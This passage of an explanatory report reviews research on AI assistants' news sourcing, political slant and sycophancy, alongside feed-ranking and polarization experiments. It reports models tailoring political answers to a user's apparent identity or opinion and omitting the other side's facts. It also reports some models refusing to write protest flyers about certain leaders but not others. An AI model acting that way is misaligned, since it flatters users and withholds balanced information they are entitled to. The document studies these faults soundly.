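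Iceland is a counterexample. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tested an AI system that searched the web and found that 57% of its citations to Icelandic outlets with known audiences went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The direction of the lean can therefore differ between countries, and it may depend a lot on whether the biggest outlets are missing.

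### Whether models judge the name or the story

An assistant might cite few right-leaning outlets because it finds few, or because it trusts them less. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of trust by giving twelve language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asking which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred stories attributed to certain outlets, and they largely agreed about which outlets were best.

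The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. For each event, a model chose one of three articles. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles now labelled with the outlets they favoured. Models would pick a right-leaning story if it appeared to come from a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes made them choose left-leaning and centrist articles more often.

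Khan and colleagues don't say whether the models' preferences are good or bad. Trusting a name can be sensible, and the resident would reasonably believe a rent figure from Reuters sooner than the same figure from a site she had never heard of. But a model that relies on names may pass over a well-evidenced article and accept a weak one, which should worry people who put accuracy first. Most of the models tested were small, and they chose one article rather than summarising several, so the effect in today's assistants could be larger or smaller.

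Specific instructions may work better than a general request to be fair. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling one model to prioritize price increased how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. An instruction such as "use at least two local newspapers" might change the resident's sources more than "don't be biased", though Khan and colleagues did not test this with news. If such instructions work, they would strengthen the case for letting users choose.

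### State media and the language of the question

Carragher and Carley found no significant preference for state-controlled media in the Ahrefs data, which comes mainly from English questions. They then examined the conversations Yang had used, where 40% of the prompts were not in English. When people asked questions in their own country's language and the answers cited that country's outlets, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic.

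State outlets received 1.01 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while the commercial outlets received only 0.61 times. The gap therefore comes mostly from AI assistants under-citing large commercial outlets. One possible reason is that state media rarely charge readers or block AI companies, but the study doesn't test this.

State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Most of the difference came from Russia and China, which accounted for 391 citations to state media in the native-language answers. Vietnam, which had the third-largest number of citations overall, accounted for 16, so applying the 1.65 figure to every country with state media would be unwise.

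English speakers see such sources too. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test in which four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. This may be largely due to the search results they use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers mostly linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as traditional search engines did. The chatbots were also less likely than search engines to give a reader only the false story. An answer about a war may need to cite a government's outlet to report what that government claims, so the citation alone doesn't mean the answer repeats propaganda.

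### Political sites that look like local newspapers

A more serious failure occurs when readers can't tell that a source is partisan. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots in September 2026 with election questions involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer called the site partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

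ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. With about 24 answers per chatbot, the gap between those two is probably real, but the order of the others could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard chose questions involving sites it already knew about, so the overall rate for election questions is probably lower. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. An independent repeat of the audit would therefore be useful, though anyone can check whether an answer links to a particular site.

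Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A chatbot without political bias could produce the same imbalance by drawing on whatever was available, so campaigns have an incentive to publish as much as they can.

A month later, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was citing another such network, while Google's products avoided promoting it. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive congressional races, roughly half of those NPR collected. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo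 Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about him. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

Supporters of both parties have used this tactic. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) described at least 51 sites created by Democratic operatives. CJR's *Pink slime network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* traced $1.6 million from political fundraising committees to a network that served conservative groups.

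These sites also show how a rule requiring diverse sources could backfire. Each candidate that the Beacon's network promotes has a second site with opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. An answer that cited both sites would count as using two outlets, though both exist to promote the same person. A company required to cite at least five outlets might welcome such sites because they are free and plentiful. Supporters of such a rule would do better to ask companies to state next to each link who owns the source, or that the owner is unknown, and which campaign the source serves.

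### Whether using several assistants would help

Yang compared the mix of news outlets that different models cited, on a scale where 1 means the same mix. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. Switching companies therefore changes a reader's sources much more than switching models within one company. Changing the user's profile would probably make little difference. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, found that the types of publisher cited in political answers varied between systems but hardly changed with the profile.

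Using several assistants can give the resident many more news outlets without much more political range. If she got equal numbers of news citations from OpenAI's models and Perplexity, Reuters' share would be about 12% on Yang's figures, down from 22.8% with OpenAI's models alone, because Reuters makes up only 1.5% of Perplexity's news citations. But even if she used all three providers equally, right-leaning outlets would supply only about 0.8% of her news citations.

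The assistants' preferences may also be less independent than they look. Carragher and Carley found that two AI systems' rankings of outlets typically had a correlation of 0.65, compared with the roughly 0.26 they would have expected if each system had only been following web traffic in its own way. This makes it less likely that competition alone will produce external pluralism, at least while the companies' models learn from similar text. Carragher and Carley still conclude that a reader gets meaningfully more variety from several systems than from one, and people who favour user choice can fairly cite that finding. But few people will put every question to several systems, so the benefit would mostly depend on software that does it for them.

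### Whether more outlets bring more viewpoints

Citing more outlets probably reduces political slant a little. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* found that the engines relying on the fewest distinct sites tended to cite sources with a stronger political slant. The comparison covers only a handful of engines, which differ in many other ways, and it measures the slant of the sites rather than the arguments in the answers.

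Different sources can also lead to much the same content. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which five AI search systems covered about as many topics as Google's ordinary results, despite using very different sources. Newspapers often print the same agency report, so an answer on rent control could cite four newspapers but contain only one reporter's account. An answer with many links may also draw on few publishers. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that several of the sites Baidu's Chinese-language summaries cited most often were parts of Baidu itself. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detection program on the sources their four tools had cited, and it classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Some of those pages may just reword other pages, which would add outlets but no new arguments.

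A government that required a political mix of outlets would also need an official list of which ones are left-wing and which are right-wing. Yang's labels show how open to dispute such a list would be, and people who distrust government standards would have good reason to object.

Researchers could test how much extra outlets contribute by having an assistant answer the same questions using three outlets and then ten, with answers of the same length. They could then ask landlords, tenants and lodgers which of their own arguments appeared only in the ten-outlet answers.

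## Political slant and agreement with the user in AI answers

An AI assistant can fetch good articles on both sides of rent control and still write a one-sided answer. If it leans against rent control no matter who asks, it has a political slant, and landlords and tenants both read mostly landlords' arguments. It may instead lean against rent control for a user who once mentioned owning two flats, and lean in favour when her tenant asks the same question. This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the views its user has stated or seems to hold, and it gives each of them mostly arguments they already accept.

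### Giving a model a questionnaire

The simplest test for slant is to have a model fill in a political questionnaire. The Political Compass, for example, has respondents rate how strongly they agree with statements about economic and social issues, then converts their answers into a position on a chart. Models often come out left of centre.

Paul Röttger and co-authors published the best-known critique of this method in 2024. Many models don't pick an option, so researchers force them to, for example by telling them they must choose. Röttger and co-authors found that models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced, and that answers also changed with the method of forcing and with small changes in wording.

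OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use. A model could choose "strongly agree" for a statement supporting rent caps and still give both sides to a user who asks an ordinary question about them. Questionnaires are therefore weak evidence of how models answer questions about the news.

Very short answers cause a similar problem. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a widely shared test that made models answer political questions in 30 words or fewer. ChatGPT reportedly gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time in that test, but according to the post, it usually gave both sides under realistic conditions. The criticism is fair for conversations, but a news alert from an agent may have little more room than 30 words.

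### Asking readers of both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 AI models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford GSB.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats, so the result is hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). But in *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers the major models released by late summer 2025, Hall reports that people rated Elon Musk's Grok the most left-wing.

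This method measures how answers look to Americans, not whether they are fair. An answer that says humans are warming the planet may look left-leaning to many readers and still be right. An answer about public healthcare might look left-wing in Texas but ordinary in Sweden.

The researchers also found that a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans, and that users were more satisfied with the answers. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, telling models not to favour any outlet did little to change which outlets they preferred. A company may therefore find it easier to correct an assistant's wording than its choice of sources.

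### Asking the same thing from opposite sides

An auditor can also make two opposing requests and compare the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of rent control and the other for an essay against it. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for *even-handedness*. Anthropic also measured how often the responses acknowledged the opposing side.

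| Model | Even-handedness | Responses that acknowledged the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The two columns measure different things. A model that wrote equally passionate essays, one against the cap for a landlord and one in favour of it for a tenant, would be perfectly even-handed, but neither reader would learn about the other side. A one-sided answer is fine when people ask for a persuasive essay, but not when they ask an open question. The test included both kinds of request.

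The difference could also explain Grok's odd results. A model can help both sides equally well on request and still give answers that most readers find left-wing when it isn't asked to take a side.

Anthropic designed this test, used its own model as the grader, and gave Claude a system prompt that told it to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and when GPT-5 was used as a grader, its even-handedness grades matched those of Anthropic's grader 92% of the time. The grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

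OpenAI's evaluation varies the tone of the question as well as its politics. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. A model then grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
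- refusing to answer without a good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. The three most common faults were uneven coverage, stating opinions, and amplifying the user's opinions.

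OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If, say, one response in 200 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

More importantly for news, the evaluation leaves out web search. A model could score highly and still write slanted news answers because its searches returned mostly one side's articles. Anthropic's and OpenAI's results also date from autumn 2025, and both companies have released newer models since. The tests are more useful for showing which faults to look for than for judging which assistant is most slanted today.

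### Slant in news summaries

None of these tests asked models to summarise the news. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had four models summarise 20,344 US news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each model wrote a pro-Democratic, a pro-Republican and a neutral summary of every article. The researchers then trained a program to tell the neutral summaries from the partisan ones. If *diff* is how well the program can do this, their index is:

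P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

Suppose the program can tell neutral summaries from Democratic ones 70% of the time and from Republican ones 73% of the time. Then P is −3 percentage points, which means the neutral summaries are slightly more like the Democratic ones.

The average was negative on all five issues, from −2.1 for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 for guns, where the largest gap was −9.5. In one example, the default summary of an article about hoax reports of school shootings called for gun control.

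These gaps are mostly small, and the index can be misleading. If a model writes exaggerated Republican summaries and mild Democratic ones, its neutral summaries will look Democratic by comparison even if they are fair. The study also tested early models, such as LLaMA-7B and PaLM 2, so it is more useful for showing how to measure slant in summaries than for judging the summaries people read now.

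### Leans that come from governments

A model can pick up a political slant that its developer did not want. In China, the government writes some newspaper articles and tells papers to print them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how such text could affect what AI assistants say.

The researchers began with a large public collection of web pages that developers use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, almost a quarter of the documents mentioning them contained such passages. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would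 still train on most of this material.

The researchers then gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese state-controlled news about similar events had a weaker effect.

Commercial models showed the pattern this experiment would lead us to expect. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine people compare them without knowing which was which. The raters chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions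 on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that when asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that it isn't generally considered one, but said in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to describe governments more favorably in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data they train on. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study could have other explanations, but together the studies make a strong case. They also repeated three of the six studies with the newest models available when the paper came out.

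Models can treat governments differently even when every request is in English. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). On average, the models refused 14% of requests about five places that allow such criticism, including the US and Japan, and 34% of requests about five that punish it, including China and Saudi Arabia.

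Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyer all five times for Donald Trump and for King Charles. It refused all five times for Xi Jinping, for the Saudi crown prince and for the king of Thailand, sometimes adding that it wouldn't do this for any political leader. Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer or a limerick, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

The Board doesn't claim to know the cause. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, which protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. But they were also more likely to advise against protesting in the repressive countries, often because of the danger to protesters.

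The test suggests that someone who asked for the strongest case from these governments' critics could get less help with some countries than with others. It involved flyers, not news summaries, so it doesn't show that summaries leave those critics out.

### Answers that follow the user

An assistant can tailor its politics to what a user says or to who the user seems to be. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models to comment on them. Some prompts added a description of the user, such as "Committed Conservative", some added a passionate opinion in the user's own voice, and others had both or neither. Three AI judges scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

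All 13 models moved towards the politics that the description suggested, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that reacted most to descriptions tended to react least to stated opinions. Descriptions moved Kimi K2.5 across a range of 15.8 points, but stated opinions pushed it about 5 points away from the user's view. Llama 3.3 moved 4.6 points for descriptions and 10.3 for opinions. An audit that tested only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's sycophancy.

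The assumed identity sometimes outweighed what the user had said. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's response moved 6.9 points to the right. If the resident were a landlord who supported the rent cap, an assistant that behaved this way could give her the case against it because landlords usually oppose rent caps.

The judges also recorded how the responses became one-sided.

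| What the model knew about the user | Treated one side as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Once a model knew both a user's identity and opinion, it was over four times as likely to leave out one side's facts or arguments. Knowing only the user's identity caused fewer obvious faults than knowing an opinion, but it still clearly shifted the models' stances, so users would find this kind of sycophancy harder to notice.

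The experiment may exaggerate sycophancy in answers about news, because the researchers asked for an opinion on each item and gave the model a fuller political profile than most assistants would have. But each test was a single exchange, and a long conversation could produce more sycophancy. The AI judges' scores correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 responses, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one model's score.

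A much smaller study of ChatGPT found something similar. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created one user with typical Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, one with typical Democratic views, and one with no stated views. They gave ChatGPT the views, without naming a party, through either its memory or custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects.

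When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security to the Republican user with custom instructions, and automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic one. Its answers to the user with no stated views shared more words with its answers to the Democratic user (0.31 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with its answers to the Republican user (0.25 to 0.26). This fits a default lean to the left, though counting shared words is a crude way to compare arguments.

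In the study most relevant to news, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found no link between a user's politics and the news stories ChatGPT chose. The stories varied a lot from one day to the next, even for the same user. The wording may have differed, however. Of six headlines about the collapse of the Gaza ceasefire, three named Israel as having broken it, and none of those three went to the Republican user. But with only 30 news items, the study could easily have missed a real effect or found a false one.

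### Questions that lead the answer

The way people ask questions can also make an assistant's answers one-sided. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

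The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that opposed it. Someone with three queries in favour and two against would score 20%. The average score was about 1% with the search engine and 15–16% with the chatbot. Links to the chatbot's sources made no difference. People typed keywords into the search engine but wrote to the chatbot in sentences, which gave them more room for opinions. One participant began a question about student debt by calling American colleges "greedy".

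Participants' opinions on the topic didn't change measurably, and their essays were equally one-sided whichever system they had used, perhaps because the chatbot's answers were balanced. But when they later read two new articles, the chatbot users preferred the one that agreed with them by a much wider margin than other participants did (1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8).

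In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared the neutral chatbot with one that favoured each user's view and one that opposed it. With the agreeable chatbot, the imbalance in people's queries rose to 43%, a feedback loop in which one-sided answers lead people to ask more one-sided questions. The opposing chatbot didn't make queries significantly more balanced than the neutral one did.

People rated the agreeable chatbot only slightly more biased than the neutral one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But they noticed when a chatbot was biased against them. If this holds more widely, companies will get many complaints about slant but very few about sycophancy.

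The experiments used a 2023 model, covered three American topics and took each person about 20 minutes, so today's assistants may behave differently. People presumably still ask leading questions, though. An assistant could search using a neutral version of the question as well as the one the user typed.

### Why slant and sycophancy need different remedies

Four hypothetical assistants each answer "Does rent control work?" for a landlord and for her tenant. A judge scores each answer from −10 (entirely for rent control) to +10 (entirely against it).

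| Assistant | Landlord's answer | Tenant's answer | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| C | +6 | −6 | 0 | 12 |
| D | +3 | −9 | −3 | 12 |

The average measures slant, and the gap measures sycophancy. C's one-sided answers cancel out in the average, so by that measure alone C would look as neutral as A and better than B, which leans slightly but gives both neighbours the same answer.

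A company can correct slant by changing the default for everyone, for example with a standing instruction to be neutral or better-balanced training data. Moving all of D's answers three points towards the landlords' side would turn D into C, which has a perfect average but the same gap of 12.

Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona through the system prompt. The persona substantially changed where the models' answers fell between left and right, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion then moved those answers. An instruction that makes an assistant more neutral on average may therefore barely reduce its sycophancy.

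Correcting an assistant's political slant can worsen its tendency to agree with users. Suppose conservatives complain that an assistant leans left, and the company trains it to agree more with users who seem conservative. Its average answer moves to the centre and the complaints stop, but conservatives now see less of the other side. Fisher and colleagues list leaning the way the user leans as one way to approximate neutrality, so a company could describe this policy as neutral.

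Sycophancy is easier to measure fairly than slant, because an auditor only has to compare the answers one assistant gives to different users. If a landlord and a tenant get different evidence about the same rent cap, anyone can object without defining balance. To measure slant, someone has to decide where the centre is, and on a settled question the right answer may not be in the centre. People who distrust any official standard of balance could therefore accept a requirement to test for sycophancy and publish the results much more easily than a rule about slant.

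Some differences between the answers users get are legitimate. If the resident asks how the cap would affect her, the assistant should take her two flats into account, because the rules for landlords differ from those for tenants, but her flats are irrelevant to the evidence on whether rent control works. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that companies shouldn't personalise answers when people ask for information. That goes a little too far, since someone new to a subject may need a simpler explanation than an expert does. A company could let memory affect the length and difficulty of an answer but not its arguments.

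## What exposure to other views does, and what it costs users

A rule requiring diverse viewpoints could have at least four aims, and achieving one of them might do nothing for the others:

- *Knowledge*: the resident learns more about the rent cap and could explain the tenants' argument correctly.
- *Tolerance*: she accepts that tenants may campaign for the cap and is willing to hear them out, even if she dislikes them.
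- *Less hostility*: she dislikes them less.
- *Fair representation*: the tenants' case appears in what voters read, whatever effect it has on her.

She could still oppose the cap in every case. Most of the experiments focus on hostility, which researchers usually measure with a *feeling thermometer*. People rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the gap between the two ratings shows how much more they like their own side.

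### More of the other side, or less of one's own

The best-known warning comes from an experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a bot that retweeted politicians and opinion leaders from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

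In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) offered randomly chosen Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, with more encouraging results. News from the other side made people less hostile to the other party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets even when they had subscribed to them, so users who ask for both sides may still not get both.

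*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* compares these two experiments and notes that one used opinion leaders and the other news outlets. That could easily matter, since politicians often write tweets to rally supporters. The experiments also measured partly different things. Bail and colleagues' result concerns opinions on policy, and Levy's improvement concerns feelings about people, so someone could become more conservative and less hostile to liberals at the same time.

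*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the Meta experiment that cut like-minded posts by about a third. The experiment involved 23,377 people and ran for three months around the 2020 US election. Posts from friends, Pages and Groups on the user's own side made up 36.2% of the altered feeds, compared with 53.7% of normal feeds.

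Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning. The share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, or about 16 more posts a day. Only about 7% of the posts the median US user sees are about politics, so the change may have added just one political post a day from the other side.

Reducing the number of like-minded posts in people's Facebook feeds had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including hostility, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to detect a change in hostility of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the null result isn't just due to a small sample. The effects were no different among people who had joined Facebook recently, which is slight evidence that years of earlier use had not already fixed everyone's attitudes. Compared with the control group, people didn't spend significantly less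 time on Facebook, but they clicked on, liked or shared the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate and reacted to the other side's posts at a lower rate.

### Changing the tone instead

Partisan hostility can fall even when a feed shows no greater diversity of views. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and slightly up in others'.

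Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* describes a ten-day experiment with more than 1,200 volunteers before the 2024 US election. Volunteers who saw fewer hostile posts felt two to three degrees warmer towards the other party than those with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more felt colder. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

The resident would then hear from as many landlords as before, but from fewer who call tenants parasites. If the aim is to reduce hostility, a rule about tone might work better than a rule about viewpoints, but someone would have to decide which posts are too hostile.

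### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such ideas. The test began as a competition in which academics submitted designs for *rankers*, programs that rearrange a feed. A panel of judges helped to choose three, and the organisers added two of their own.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and covered Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that sent roughly the first 50 posts of each feed to the researchers' server. Depending on the ranker, the server reordered the posts, removed some or added new ones. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so everyone experienced the same delay.

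The table gives changes in hostility and reported experience in standard deviations, and changes in time in minutes a day across the three platforms. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Hostility | Experience | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
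| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative defending abortion rights | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |
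| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.19 |

Add News comes closest to a rule about diverse sources. Its designers picked 95 outlets that two rating companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered highly reliable. The ranker weighted left-leaning outlets at 25%, moderate ones at 50% and right-leaning ones at 25%. The added posts could make up at most 15% of what a person saw in a day, and the ranker removed nothing to make room for them.

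The software picked news for each user that resembled what had recently appeared in her feed. The designers relied on the mix of outlets for balance and didn't try to preserve that balance when choosing posts for each user. The resident, whose feed is full of landlords, might therefore have received mostly stories about landlords' problems. Nobody in the experiment received extra news from one side only, so the experiment can't show whether the balance mattered or whether any reliable news would have had the same effect. Add News also started late, in October, so its users received about three months of added news before the final survey in January.

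### What 0.03 standard deviations means

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a change of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone in the middle past about 1% of the other participants. If a researcher picked one person at random from those with a new ranker and one from the control group, the person with the new ranker would be less hostile about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect.

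On the feeling thermometer, people rated their own party about 40 degrees above the other on average. The rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees, a change that was significant only at the looser 10% level. About half of the drop in the hostility index came from people liking their own party a little less, which not everyone would count as a benefit.

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. That is correct, but it sounds impressive mainly because the gap grows so slowly. A better argument for rankers is that a platform could apply one to everyone and leave it on. One-off exercises, such as a single conversation or video, narrow the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects tend to fade. The extension also didn't change feeds on people's phones,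 where most social media use happens, and it couldn't change what politicians and journalists posted. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted a ranker, but nobody has measured one.

The effect may also be partly luck. The study had ten main outcomes, registered in advance, and if the rankers had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the dropout rate didn't differ between groups.

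However, all five rankers moved hostility in the same direction, and earlier experiments found changes of similar size. Stray and colleagues put the change at 0.96 degrees in Levy's experiment and 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues'. The most likely explanation is therefore a small real effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post about the results, suggests that the Meta experiments found no effect because they tested different changes. Showing people more of the other side may do less than showing them posts that both sides can accept.

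### Knowledge and tolerance

Add News did not increase people's knowledge, which was its designers' main goal. Each survey showed participants five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had made false, and asked which events had happened. In one false headline, Kamala Harris promised to ban fracking. People with Add News scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, an improvement of more than about 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely.

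This counts against the idea that a more varied feed will produce better-informed voters, but spotting a false headline is different from understanding an opponent. The resident could fail the quiz and still have learned why tenants want the cap. A better test of understanding would have landlords write out the tenants' case and tenants grade it. An assistant may also teach people more than a feed does, because they asked it a question and are waiting for the answer.

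There is little evidence that the rankers made people more tolerant either. Participants found it no easier to see things from the other party's point of view, and their support for political violence didn't change. They did become slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100, but people can trust strangers without accepting that their opponents have a right to be heard.

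### Conversations with a chatbot from the other side

Chatbots can expose people to other views much more directly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,750 people either talked with a chatbot that spoke for the other party or had a conversation about cats and dogs. When the researchers later offered everyone a conversation across party lines, 66% chose it. The reported correlation implies that the share was about nine percentage points higher among people who had talked with the political chatbot. This is some of the best evidence that such contact increases tolerance, because it records what people chose rather than how they said they felt.

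Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested which kind of conversation reduces polarization. They had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The table compares each of the other versions with the one in which the chatbot posed as a supporter of the participant's own party and agreed.

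| Chatbot | Change in the thermometer gap (degrees) | Change in satisfaction (on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 |

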